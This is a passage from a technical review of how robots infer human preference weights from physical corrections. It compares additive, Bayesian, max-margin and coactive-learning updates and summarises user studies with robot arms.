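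*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) presents a related rule that replaces the learning rate with the gain of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity through noisy measurements. The filter treats θ as the unknown and the feature counts of the corrected trajectory as the measurement. It linearises the relation between θ and the feature counts of the best trajectory, and the update becomes a gain matrix times ΔΦ. The two rules coincide if K is invertible and the filter's measurement matrix and noise covariance both equal K. Losey and O'Malley instead assume that the person intends the best trajectory, with no effort penalty, and let the designer choose the noise covariance. They also let θ drift a little between corrections, which stops the gain from shrinking to zero.

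Computing K requires taking second derivatives of the features and solving a linear system with one equation per trajectory coordinate. Levine and Koltun report that linear solvers make this feasible for paths of moderate length, and they give approximate methods whose running time grows linearly with path length. The robot already runs a trajectory optimiser after each correction, so speed alone is a weak reason to drop the quadratic term. A better reason is that some features lack smooth second derivatives, such as a penalty that begins abruptly at the edge of a laptop.

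### A one-dimensional example

Let the trajectory again be a single number x, and let the reward be

R = −½x² + θx.

The first part has a known weight and pulls the robot towards x = 0. The weight θ on x is unknown. The best plan is x_r = θ, so a robot with θ̂ = 0 plans to stay at x = 0. Suppose λ = α = 1 and the person moves the robot to x_h = 0.5.

The feature difference is 0.5, and the additive update gives θ̂ = 0.5. The normaliser ∫ exp(θx − 1.5x²) dx equals exp(θ²/6) times a constant, so the exact log-posterior is 0.5θ − θ²/6 − θ²/2, which has its maximum at θ = 0.375. The Laplace approximation is exact here and the determinant is constant, because the reward is quadratic and θ multiplies a linear feature. With K = 1/3, the preconditioned formula also gives 0.5/(1 + 1/3) = 0.375.

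After one correction, the additive estimate is 0.5 and the exact one is 0.375, which is a tolerable error. The error grows if the person repeats the correction while the robot's plan stays at zero. After ten corrections, the additive estimate is 5.0, while the exact estimate is 5/(1 + 10/3) = 1.15 and approaches 1.5 as the corrections continue. Given the effort penalty, a person with θ = 1.5 would most probably make a correction of exactly 0.5, so repeating it moves the estimate toward 1.5 but not past it.

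The additive estimate has no such limit because the published log-likelihood, θ·ΔΦ, is linear in θ and so has no maximum. If some weights explain a correction well, larger weights in the same direction explain it better. Only the prior restrains the estimate, and its strength stays fixed while the evidence grows with every correction. At θ = 5, the published likelihood summed over all possible corrections is 64 times its sum at θ = 0, although both sums should be 1. The published likelihood therefore overstates the evidence each correction provides for θ = 5 over θ = 0 by a factor of 64.

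Adding a linear function to the logarithm of a Gaussian density shifts the mean but doesn't change the variance, so the approximate posterior still has variance α after any number of corrections. In this example, the exact posterior variance falls from 1 to 0.23 after ten corrections.

### Why replanning restores stability

After each update, the robots in both papers compute the best trajectory for the new θ̂, and the person responds to that new plan. In the one-dimensional example, suppose a person's true weight is 1.5 and they always make the most probable correction under the model, which closes a third of the gap between the robot's plan and their own optimum. The first correction is 0.5, as before. The robot then plans x = 0.5, so the next correction is 0.33, and the one after that is 0.22.

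| Corrections | Additive, plan fixed | Additive, replanning | Exact posterior maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.47 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

The exact column is the same with or without replanning because the exact calculation accounts for the plan the person started from. The additive update does not account for that plan, so it relies on the person's reaction. With replanning, it approaches 1.5 faster than the exact posterior does because its steps do not shrink. This is an advantage only while the corrections are free of noise, since a constant step also keeps responding to every random error.

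Replanning also supports reading the additive update as an online gradient step, which is how Bajcsy and colleagues describe it. The step moves uphill on the log-posterior using only the newest correction. The gradient of the exact log-likelihood is Φ(ξ_h) minus the average feature counts that the model predicts for θ. At θ̂, the quadratic term has zero gradient and that average is close to Φ(ξ_r), so ΔΦ points in nearly the same direction as the log-posterior's gradient if the determinant is unimportant. This justification is weaker than a claim to have found the MAP estimate, but it needs fewer approximations. It also requires a current plan, because once θ̂ has moved, the difference from an old ξ_r no longer approximates this gradient.

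The largest step size α that still reduces the error depends on how strongly the person pushes. If they close a fraction c of the gap, each additive update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αc, so the error shrinks when αc is between 0 and 2. When αc is between 1 and 2, the estimate overshoots but still converges, and when αc is above 2, its oscillations grow. In the example, c is 1/3, so any positive α below 6 works. If the person pushes all the way to their optimum, c is 1 and α must be below 2.

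Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, derive a general form of this condition by treating the update as a dynamical system whose resting point is the true weight vector θ*. In the notation used here, a correction brings the estimate closer to θ* if

α‖ΔΦ‖² < 2(θ* − θ̂)·ΔΦ.

A correction can violate this condition by pointing away from the true weights or by being too large. In their example, a person keeps over-correcting a robot arm that carries a cup past a pitcher, so the robot alternates between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it. They call the condition sufficient for convergence, but it is sufficient only if the corrections stay informative. Corrections that halve in size each time can satisfy it at every step and still add up to too little to reach the true weights.

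Mehta and colleagues then modify the rule by training a neural network in advance, on simulated people, to add a term to each update so that more corrections meet the condition. They cap the added term at the size of the original one. In simulations with 100 artificial users of a robot arm, the modified rule produced lower regret than the plain gradient rule, both when the users' noise resembled the training noise and when it was greater. When the users' preferences came from a distribution that the training had not covered, the two rules did not differ significantly (p = 0.40). A wrong prior over θ* can therefore cancel the advantage. However, Mehta and colleagues report that their method still outperformed the alternatives with no prior, provided that its model of the person was accurate.

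One guarantee does not depend on how far people push. Since ξ_r has the highest reward under θ̂, the person's trajectory cannot score higher under θ̂, and therefore θ̂·ΔΦ ≤ 0. It follows that

‖θ̂ + αΔΦ‖² = ‖θ̂‖² + 2αθ̂·ΔΦ + α²‖ΔΦ‖² ≤ ‖θ̂‖² + α²‖ΔΦ‖².

If the robot's estimate starts at zero and no feature difference is longer than B, the length of the estimate after n corrections is at most αB√n with replanning, but can reach αBn without it. For 100 corrections, these bounds are 10αB and 100αB.

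*Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011) calls the same update the preference perceptron and proves a regret bound for it. In each round the system offers the option it currently rates highest, and the user returns a better one. If every answer recovers at least a fraction κ of the shortfall from the best option, the average shortfall over T rounds is at most B‖θ*‖/(κ√T). *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) points out that, unlike the standard perceptron, this algorithm never requires the user to supply the best option. The update also follows from max-margin learning.

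This result bounds the reward lost by the robot's plans but does not guarantee accurate weights. It also assumes that the robot learns every weight and finds the best trajectory. If a trajectory optimiser finds only a local optimum, the person's version can score higher even under θ̂. Losey and colleagues also hold the weight on speed fixed in their simulations, so the inequality θ̂·ΔΦ ≤ 0 does not directly apply to the weights they learn.

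The estimate also depends on how quickly the robot replans. In their algorithm, the robot updates and replans at every time step during a push. If planning took five time steps, one continuous push would produce five updates from the same plan, and the estimate in the one-dimensional example would be 2.5 instead of the 1.30 obtained with a fresh plan each time. Losey and colleagues recompute the whole path from start to goal so that the person can feel what the robot plans to do. If the path always began at the arm's current position, the arm would not resist the person's hand, and people could not tell whether the robot still needed correcting.

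A planar simulation in the same paper compares learning from a person's corrections with only following the corrected path. The person wanted a cup of coffee kept away from a laptop. One simulated robot adopted each deformed trajectory as its new plan without changing θ̂. Another used the same deformations to update θ̂ and then replanned. After four corrections, the learning robot followed the desired path by itself. The deforming robot needed more corrections and more effort because each deformation changed the path only locally.

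### The first user study

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten members of the University of California, Berkeley community, using a JACO2, a robot arm with seven joints. All ten had technical backgrounds and, according to the journal version, none had used the robot before. In each task, the arm carried a cup from a start to a goal with an objective that was wrong in one respect. It let the cup tilt in the first task, carried the cup too high above the table in the second, and passed over a laptop in the third. Participants had to correct the arm's motion with as little physical effort as possible.

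Each participant worked with two versions of the robot. One used the additive update and replanned during the task. The other used only impedance control, which yields to a push and then returns to the original path. Participants completed a practice task and then attempted each of the three tasks twice with each version, in counterbalanced order. The experimenters would not have known participants' private preferences, so they chose the true objective themselves and showed participants the desired path beforehand.

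The learning robot required less force (F(1,116) = 86.29) and less interaction time (F(1,116) = 75.52), and its paths had a lower task cost (F(1,116) = 21.85), all with p < 0.0001. Task cost was the absolute difference between the robot's path and the desired path on the one feature that needed correcting. The 116 degrees of freedom are the 120 trials, twelve per participant, minus four fitted averages, so the test appears to treat trials by the same person as independent, which overstates its precision. However, the effects are large, and the questionnaire results favour learning just as clearly with only nine degrees of freedom for error.

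| Questionnaire scale (1 to 7, higher is better) | Impedance | Learning | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot understood the task | 1.70 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| Little effort needed | 1.25 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| The robot collaborated | 1.80 | 4.80 | < 0.0001 |
| Easy to anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.82 |
| Its response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 | 0.37 |

Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode". This could happen if a large feature difference moved θ̂ far enough to change the best plan abruptly, but the study did not examine the cause.

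The comparison is strong evidence that a robot should learn from a push instead of ignoring it. It is much weaker evidence for the derivation, because the study included no other learning rule. Each task had two features, speed and the one that mattered, and a single unknown weight. A robot that raised or lowered that weight by a fixed amount, depending on the direction of the push, might have done as well. With one weight, K is a single number, so preconditioning would only have changed the length of each step. Participants also knew the objective they had to teach, so the results do not show whether the noisily rational model describes how people push when they follow their own preferences.

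## Reaching the same rule from max-margin learning

The additive update predates its derivation for physical corrections. In 2006, robotics researchers arrived at nearly the same step by looking for weights under which an expert's path scores better than every alternative. Machine-learning researchers later proved that the step works even when people offer only small improvements. Neither argument assumes the noisily rational model, so together they show how much of the rule holds without it. The first argument also leads to a second Bayesian derivation, which uses a limit instead of the Laplace approximation.

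### Maximum Margin Planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted outdoor vehicles to choose routes as an expert would, without engineers tuning the cost of grass, roads and buildings by hand. An expert draws a path ξ_h on a map, and the method searches for weights under which a planner would choose that path. Many weights qualify, including zero, which makes all paths equally good. The method therefore also demands a margin that grows with how bad the alternative is. For every trajectory ξ,

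θ·Φ(ξ_h) + ζ ≥ θ·Φ(ξ) + L(ξ).

The loss L(ξ) is zero for the expert's path and positive for other paths. For example, it could count the places that ξ visits and the expert's path does not. The slack ζ allows constraint violations, with a penalty. Among the remaining weight vectors, the method favors shorter ones.

There is one such constraint for every trajectory, but a planner can check them all at once. It only has to find the trajectory ξ_L with the highest sum of reward and loss, because no other trajectory violates the constraint by more. Substituting this worst violation for ζ turns the problem into minimising

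c(θ) = max_ξ [θ·Φ(ξ) + L(ξ)] − θ·Φ(ξ_h) + (ρ/2)‖θ‖²,

where ρ sets how strongly the method penalises long weight vectors. The function is convex, but it has kinks where the best trajectory changes, and there it has no gradient. Ratliff and colleagues use a subgradient instead, the slope of a plane that touches the function and never rises above it. One subgradient is Φ(ξ_L) − Φ(ξ_h) + ρθ, so a step of size η against it gives

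θ̂ ← (1 − ηρ)θ̂ + η[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_L)].

Without the loss, the planner returns ξ_r, the best trajectory under θ̂. If we also set ρ to zero, the old weights no longer decay, and the step becomes θ̂ ← θ̂ + ηΔΦ. Ratliff and colleagues had already suggested that an online version could learn from corrections to a suggested path. Losey and colleagues note that the update matches their own rule if the robot treats each correction as a new demonstration.

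The rules match only if the penalty is proportional to ζ. Ratliff and colleagues also allow a squared penalty, which they used in their experiments. Without the loss and the decay, the squared penalty gives the step −2η(θ̂·ΔΦ)ΔΦ, which is larger when the correction contradicts the current estimate more strongly.

Without the loss and the decay, c(θ) has a trivial minimum of zero at θ = 0. An algorithm that fully minimised it could stop there and learn nothing. The online rule takes only one step per correction, and at θ̂ = 0, where all paths tie, that step depends on which path the robot happens to plan. As a better safeguard for designers with prior knowledge, Ratliff and colleagues suggest penalising the distance from a prior guess instead of from zero. That penalty has the same form as the logarithm of the Gaussian prior behind the additive update.

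### One update with and without the loss

The mug example needs a third, very high path to show what the loss does. Its feature counts are 0 for closeness to the table and 9 for uprightness. Suppose the loss is 0.2 for each stretch on which a path differs from the low path, which the person chose. The high path differs on three stretches and the very high path on five. The robot starts from θ̂ = (0.1, 1).

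| Path | Feature counts | Loss | Reward | Reward plus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (the person's) | (6, 8) | 0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| High (the robot's plan) | (2, 9) | 0.6 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| Very high | (0, 9) | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

Without the loss, the robot compares the low path with its own plan. The feature difference is (4, −1), and with η = 0.05 the weights become (0.3, 0.95). With the loss, the planner returns the very high path, so the difference is (6, −1) and the weights become (0.4, 0.95). A decay of ρ = 0.1 would also shrink the old weights by 0.5%.

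Both updates make the low path the best of the three, but it leads the high path by 0.25 after the update without the loss and by 0.65 after the update with it. The additive update stops as soon as the robot plans the path the person showed. Maximum Margin Planning would take another step from the weights (0.3, 0.95), because a lead of 0.25 is smaller than the required 0.6.

The extra step is sensible if the low path is the best one available, but a push may improve the path without making it the best. Suppose there is an even lower path with counts (8, 7.7) and the person's true weights are (0.5, 1). This person values the low path at 11 and the lower one at 11.7. At weights (0.3, 0.95), the robot already plans the lower path, so the person has no reason to push again. If the robot kept the old push as an example of the best path, it would take a step in the direction (−2, 0.3), away from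 what the person wants.

### The limit of a perfectly rational person

To give the subgradient step a Bayesian reading, take the noisily rational model and let the rationality β grow. With N possible trajectories, Z(θ) is a sum of N exponentials. The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most N times that term, so

max_ξ θ·Φ(ξ) ≤ (1/β) log Z(θ) ≤ max_ξ θ·Φ(ξ) + (log N)/β.

As β grows, the gap closes and (1/β) log Z(θ) tends to the best achievable reward. The log-likelihood of the person's trajectory, divided by β, therefore tends to

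θ·Φ(ξ_h) − max_ξ θ·Φ(ξ).

This is −c(θ) without the loss and decay terms. At θ̂, ξ_r attains the maximum, so a gradient ascent step adds a multiple of ΔΦ.

At finite β, the gradient subtracts the model's predicted average feature counts rather than those of a single best path. Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the same gradient for any differentiable reward, with β = 1. For the three paths in the table, the scaled gradient is (3.76, −0.77) at β = 1 and (4.23, −1.00) at β = 10, where the very high path still has a probability of 12%. By β = 100 it equals ΔΦ = (4, −1) to two decimal places. If two paths tie for best, ΔΦ is one of several valid subgradients, and the robot's choice between the paths determines which subgradient it uses.

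Dividing the log-posterior by β turns the prior's contribution into −‖θ − θ̂⁰‖²/(2αβ), which vanishes as β grows if the prior variance α stays fixed. To keep the learning rate αβ finite, α must shrink in proportion to 1/β. The posterior then narrows to a point, so this derivation gives an estimate but no measure of its uncertainty.

The effort penalty λ does not change the result. If β multiplies the penalty as well as the reward, the limit contains max_ξ [θ·Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_r‖²]. At θ̂ the robot's plan also attains this maximum, since it has the highest reward and no penalty. At other values of θ, the penalty keeps the maximising path close to the robot's plan, whereas the loss in Maximum Margin Planning favours paths far from the person's.

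Planning for a perfectly rational person takes little compute, because the robot needs only one best path per update. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost. It describes a family of route models in which the traveler chooses noisily for a set number of steps and then follows the best path to the destination. Zero noisy steps give Maximum Margin Planning, with the margin absorbed into the reward, and infinitely many give maximum entropy learning, which uses the noisily rational model for whole paths. With linear rewards, the max-margin method predicted 42.4% of car routes and 46.9% of two-wheeler routes exactly, against 45.2% and 49.1% for maximum entropy. These results come from demonstrated journeys on a road network, so the gap for pushes on a robot arm could be larger or smaller.

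### A moving maximum and a fixed score

In the Laplace derivation, a correction's score is θ·ΔΦ, which always compares ξ_h with ξ_r, whereas the large-β version compares ξ_h with the best trajectory under each θ. This second score is concave in θ because it subtracts a maximum of linear functions, which is convex. It is never positive because ξ_h is one of the available trajectories and so cannot beat the best of them.

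The fixed score is linear and unbounded. It is the tangent to the concave function at θ̂, so the two have the same slope there. A tangent to a concave function never falls below it, so the fixed score can only overstate how well other weights explain the correction. Losey and colleagues assume that the person's trajectory improves on the robot's, which makes θ·ΔΦ positive under the person's true weights, but a log-probability over a finite set of options cannot be positive.

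In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the reward is −½x² + θx, the robot plans x = 0, and the person moves it to 0.5. The fixed score is 0.5θ − 0.125. The best achievable reward is θ²/2, so the large-β score is −½(θ − 0.5)². At θ = 5, the fixed score is 2.4 and the large-β score is −10.1.

If the person repeats this correction ten times while the plan stays at zero, with α = β = 1, the fixed score gives an estimate of 5.0, while using the maximum in place of log Z(θ) gives 0.45. With further repetitions, the second estimate approaches 0.5 rather than the 1.5 found earlier, because this version has no effort penalty and treats x = 0.5 as the person's ideal position. Using the moving maximum therefore stops the estimate from growing without limit, but it also treats a partial correction as a complete one. Replanning, which stabilised the additive update in the previous section,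 avoids both problems because each new plan moves the point of tangency.

### Other learning methods as MAP estimates

*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extends the Bayesian reading to a group of methods for inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward from behaviour. Most methods for this task maximise a measure of fit, sometimes with a penalty on the reward. Choi and Kim write the likelihood as proportional to exp(βf), where f is the measure of fit, and treat the penalty as the logarithm of a prior. They use this framework to argue for MAP estimates over posterior means.

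Their list includes an early method by Ng and Russell, game-theoretic learning by Syed and Schapire, policy matching by Neu and Szepesvári, and maximum entropy learning by Ziebart and colleagues. "Value" below means the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

| Method | Measure of fit f | Prior | Is exp(βf) a normalised likelihood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from sampled trajectories | Value of the expert's behaviour minus the best achievable value | Uniform | No, but it has the large-β form |
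| Maximum Margin Planning without the loss | The same difference, raised to the power q (1 or 2) | Gaussian | No, but it has the large-β form if q = 1 |
| Game-theoretic learning | Smallest difference, over all features, between the learned policy's total and the expert's | Uniform | No |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared error between predicted and observed choice frequencies | Uniform | No |
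| Maximum entropy | Log-probability of the behaviour | Uniform | Yes, with β = 1 |

These correspondences are mostly exact as statements about optimisation, because maximising exp(βf) times a prior is the same as maximising βf plus the prior's logarithm. The entry for Maximum Margin Planning is correct as printed only for q = 1. With q = 2 it needs a minus sign, because squaring a negative difference would otherwise give the worst-fitting rewards the highest likelihood.

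Only the maximum entropy entry is exact as a statement about inference. Bayes' rule requires the probabilities of all possible behaviours to add up to 1 under each reward, but exp(βf) does not guarantee this for the other methods. The missing normalising factor can depend on θ, and leaving out such a factor reversed the conclusion in the cup-angle example. The omission matters less for the first two methods, because subtracting the best achievable value removes the part of log Z(θ) that dominates at large β.

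If the Gaussian prior is centred on zero, it brings back the trivial minimum, because zero weights maximise both the prior and the fit. The MAP estimate is then zero whatever the expert did. The loss L prevents this in the full Maximum Margin Planning method, but it does not fit in the Bayesian table. L depends on which trajectory the person chose, so adding it to the normaliser makes the probabilities of all choices sum to less than 1, by an amount that varies with θ. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Choi and Kim later proposed a broader framework that also models experts who act suboptimally.

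Ratliff and colleagues describe their method as agnostic about whether a true reward exists, because its purpose is to reproduce behaviour. The weights in a max-margin method are therefore settings for a planner, and reading them as a person's preferences requires also assuming that the person chose according to such a reward.

### The preference perceptron

In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims call the additive update the preference perceptron. They illustrate it with a search engine that lists pages A, B, C and D. If the user clicks on B and D, the engine can infer that B, D, A, C would have been a better order, though probably not the best possible one. The perceptron then adds the feature difference between the two orders to its weights, which start at zero.

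The regret bound in the previous section assumed that each answer recovers at least a fraction κ of the shortfall. Shivaswamy and Joachims relax this condition with a slack term s. Feedback is κ-informative, where θ* again stands for the person's true weights, if

θ*·ΔΦ ≥ κ [max_ξ θ*·Φ(ξ) − θ*·Φ(ξ_r)] − s.

The left side is the improvement the person made, and the bracket is the largest improvement available. The slack s ≥ 0 covers feedback that achieves less than a fraction κ of that largest improvement. In the mug example with the fourth path, the push from the high path to the low one gains 1 out of a possible 1.7, so it is κ-informative without slack for any κ up to about 0.59. The algorithm does not need κ or s as inputs.

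Shivaswamy and Joachims analysed searches by 16 students to check whether real feedback satisfies such a condition. They moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list and asked assessors to judge relevance. The new order was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Feedback remained accurate when the experimenters had secretly reversed the top ten results. These findings support the condition more for search than for robots, because clicking a link is easier than steering a seven-joint arm.

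*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) applies the algorithm to robot arms that move groceries at a checkout. The features describe how the arm bends, how the object tilts and swings, and which kinds of object it passes, so the robot can learn to keep a knife away from people. The robot samples and ranks candidate trajectories. A person then either clicks on the first one that is better than the top-ranked one, or changes a waypoint by moving the arm by hand while the motors support the arm's weight.

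An expert rated 1,300 trajectories to test the rankings. Over 20 rounds of feedback, the perceptron's average score for its top three trajectories was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect ranking. An online version of Maximum Margin Planning scored 0.46, below the 0.57 of a planner with hand-coded preferences. The online version treated every piece of feedback as optimal and retrained on all past feedback after each round. Jain and colleagues attribute its poor score to the contradictory examples that build up, the same problem as with the old mug push above. The result is evidence against keeping improvements as if they were ideal demonstrations, but not against the subgradient step, which both methods share once the loss term is removed.

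Five users also trained a Baxter robot on ten tasks. Each task took them 5.5 minutes on average, with about three clicks and two manual corrections. They relied more on manual corrections for harder tasks. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) later extended the approach to a second robot and a third type of feedback.

### A guarantee without a probability model

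Allowing slack adds a second term to the earlier regret bound. With B again the greatest length of any feature difference, and the shortfall equal to the bracket in the definition above, the result after T rounds is

average shortfall ≤ B‖θ*‖/(κ√T) + (1/κT) Σ s_t.

The proof uses a step size of 1, for which the final weights θ̂ have length at most B√T, by the earlier argument for a robot that replans after every correction. These weights are the sum of all feature differences, so θ*·θ̂ equals the total improvement that the person made. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this total is at most ‖θ*‖‖θ̂‖, and therefore at most B‖θ*‖√T. Since the person recovers at least a fraction κ of every shortfall, apart from the slack, dividing by κT gives the bound.

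No step uses the noisily rational model, a prior or independence between corrections, and the tasks may change in any way from round to round. When the robot starts from zero, the learning rate η doesn't matter because it scales every weight equally and leaves the plans unchanged. Starting from a nonzero guess θ̂⁰ adds at most 2‖θ̂⁰‖‖θ*‖/(κηT) to the average shortfall, and a small η makes a bad initial guess last longer.

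The bound is trivial until T exceeds 1/κ², because no shortfall can exceed B‖θ*‖. This takes more than four rounds if the person recovers half of the shortfall each time, and more than 100 if they recover a tenth. If the robot updates only once every k rounds, the first term grows by a factor of √k. Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. Their proof uses a new feature in every round, so it does not rule out faster learning for a robot with three features.

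Systematic errors remain in the second term, so if the slack averages 0.1 and κ is 0.5, the bound never falls below 0.2. In Shivaswamy and Joachims's experiments with noisy relevance ratings, the perceptron's average shortfall also levelled off above zero. For most of the run, it was still lower than the shortfall of a ranking method retrained on all past feedback. The perceptron experiment took about 30 minutes, compared with 20 hours for the ranking method.

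*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) shows why the proof measures improvement in reward. It first treats the person's choice as the correct answer, penalises any other choice, and replaces the penalty with a convex upper bound. The derivative of this upper bound gives the same update. However, the resulting bound on total regret grows in proportion to T, so it doesn't rule out the robot making equally bad plans forever. The paper returns to the coactive proof to recover the √T rate.

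### Good plans from wrong weights

A small shortfall does not guarantee accurate weights, as Choi and Kim's grid-world experiments show. They compared two MAP estimates with the same likelihood, one with a uniform prior and one with the Gaussian prior from which they had drawn the true weights. In the smallest problem, with 36 features, the Gaussian prior reduced the distance to the true weights from 4.45 to 0.83, but the value lost by the resulting plans hardly changed, at 0.13 with the uniform prior and 0.16 with the Gaussian. Maximum Margin Planning came almost as close to the true weights, at 0.85, but its plans lost 10.74 in value, which Choi and Kim attributed to the small amount of training data.

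Part of the reason is scale, since doubling θ̂ changes its distance from θ* but not the plans. Features that change together cause a more harmful error. Suppose that only the original high and low paths exist, and that the person's true weights are (0.5, 1). A robot with zero weights happens to plan the high path. The person pushes it down, and with a step size of 1 the weights become (4, −1). The robot then plans the low path, which the person wants, so its shortfall is zero in every later round. But its weight on uprightness is negative, even though the person values an upright mug. This error has no effect until a task offers two paths that differ only in tilt. The robot then chooses the tilted one, and the person has to correct it again.

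## Adjusting the rule for accidental, irrelevant or linked corrections

In the mug example, the additive update also lowered the weight on uprightness, which is correct only if the person meant to tilt the mug. The derivation assumes that people intend every change in the feature counts, that the robot's features can express what they want, and that their corrections are independent given θ. Researchers have relaxed each assumption by changing the likelihood, but some of the resulting updates can't be written as a one-line formula.

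### Choosing one feature per correction

Losey and colleagues handle accidental changes by assuming that a person means to alter only one feature at any moment, although they may switch to another a moment later. The robot has to infer which feature it is. If the person wants to change weight i, an ideal correction would produce the path that the robot would have planned with a slightly different θ̂_i. The feature counts would then change in the direction

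J_i = ∂Φ(ξ_r)/∂θ̂_i.

This J_i is not part of the Jacobian J used earlier. Real corrections follow J_i only roughly, so Losey and colleagues score each feature with the likelihood

P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp|J_i·ΔΦ|

and pick the feature with the highest score. The absolute value allows for people who want less of a feature as well as those who want more.

Computing J_i requires finding how the best trajectory responds to each weight, which takes too long during a push. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that changing weight i mainly changes feature i, and they replace J_i with a vector that has 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. J_i·ΔΦ then equals ΔΦ_i, so the most likely feature is the one that changed most. The robot sets every other entry of ΔΦ to zero and applies the usual update.

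The push in the mug example has a feature difference of (4, −1). If the person was equally likely beforehand to be correcting either feature, the scores e⁴ and e¹ give a 95% probability that the push was meant to correct closeness to the table. With α = 0.1, the weights move from (0.1, 1) to (0.5, 1), whereas the additive update gives (0.5, 0.9). The robot now prefers the low path, and its weight on tilt is unchanged.

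The simplification also keeps the robot from changing weights on features the person didn't mean to correct. To second order, J_i is the i-th column of the matrix K from the preconditioned update, with the effort penalty λ set to zero. If lowering the mug usually tilts it, the column for closeness might be (1, −0.5). Losey and colleagues initially take the intended feature difference to be proportional to J_i, so the update would add a multiple of (1, −0.5) to the weights. This would again teach the robot to tilt the mug, even though it had correctly identified closeness as the intended feature. With the simplified J_i, only the weight on closeness changes.

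Choosing a single feature has its own drawbacks. For a feature difference of (0.6, −0.3), the simplified likelihood gives closeness a probability of only 57%, but the robot acts as if it were certain. The rule also loses the earlier limit on how fast the weights can grow, because that limit relied on θ̂·ΔΦ never being positive. In the mug example, setting the change in tilt to zero raises θ̂·ΔΦ from −0.6 to +0.4. Which feature is chosen also depends on the features' units, as does the size of the additive update.

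### Testing the one-feature rule

In a planar simulation, a robot carried coffee to a table, and its features were path length, height above the table and distance from the person. The simulated person wanted the cup lower and did not care about its distance from them. When the person's corrections were perfect, the additive and one-feature rules performed identically. Losey and colleagues then added random errors to the corrections and a bias that pulled the cup towards the person's body. With these errors, the person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps under the additive rule and 3.56 under the one-feature rule, about a third fewer. The one-feature rule is meant to remove errors like this bias, which affected a feature the person did not care about, so the size of the gain depends on the choice of noise.

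A second user study had twelve participants and used the same JACO2 arm as the first. The robot's objective weighted speed, distance to the table and the angle of the cup. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, so only the weight on table distance was wrong. In the other task it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants knew which rule the robot was using, but nobody told them to correct one thing at a time.

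| Measure | Only the table weight wrong | Both weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of final weights with the true weights | No significant difference | One-feature rule better |
| Final error in cup angle | One-feature rule better | One-feature rule better |
| Final error in table distance | Additive update better | One-feature rule better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-feature rule | Fewer with one-feature rule |

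The one-feature rule may have done worse on table distance in the simpler task because pushes sometimes turned the cup more than they lowered it. In those cases the rule leaves the table weight unchanged, while the additive update still moves it in the right direction. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule becomes more useful as teaching gets more complex, but two tasks with two unknown weights are weak evidence for a trend.

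Participants rated the one-feature robot as better at learning what they intended (p = 0.031) and felt less need to undo corrections (p < 0.01). However, the learning rule had no significant effect on how much force they used or how long they pushed, and no significant main effect on the regret of the path the arm actually followed. The benefit was mostly in the learned weights, which would matter more on a later task than on the one in progress.

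### When the features cannot express the correction

The one-feature rule always updates some weight, even when the person cares about something the robot has no feature for. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from their body. The robot has no feature for distance to people, but the push also brings the arm nearer to the table, so the robot learns to stay close to the table.

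In a full Bayesian treatment, the robot would infer the rationality β together with the weights θ. If some θ makes the push look sensible, a high β fits well. If none does, a low β fits better. At β = 0 the posterior over θ equals the prior, so the robot ignores the push without a separate rule. To learn β, the robot has to fix the length of θ in advance.

The journal extension of this work, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), does the joint inference on full demonstrations, which the robot can process afterwards. It uses a grid of 19 weight vectors and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table, and the robot's features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop.

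When participants avoided the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led to the right weights with a high β. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a preference the robot could not represent, its belief spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β. But from a different starting position, some people who avoided their own bodies happened to avoid the laptop too. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with confidence that the person cared about avoiding the laptop. A high β therefore shows that some available θ explains the behaviour, but the person may have had a different reason for it.

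The opposite error also occurred. The table feature adds up distances from the table along the path, so the best demonstration lowers the cup to the table at once and keeps it there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot interpreted as noisy. A single demonstration did not clearly identify the right weights, but all twelve together did. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act.

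### Estimating relevance from wasted effort

Inferring β and θ jointly is too slow to do while someone is pushing the arm, so the 2018 paper estimates β first and then θ. The estimate of β depends on how efficiently the push changed the features. Let u_h be the torque the person applied, and u* the smallest torque that would have produced the same feature counts. Someone who wants the arm lower will push almost straight down, so u_h will be close to u*. Someone who wants it further from their body will push sideways, and most of that effort won't change the arm's height.

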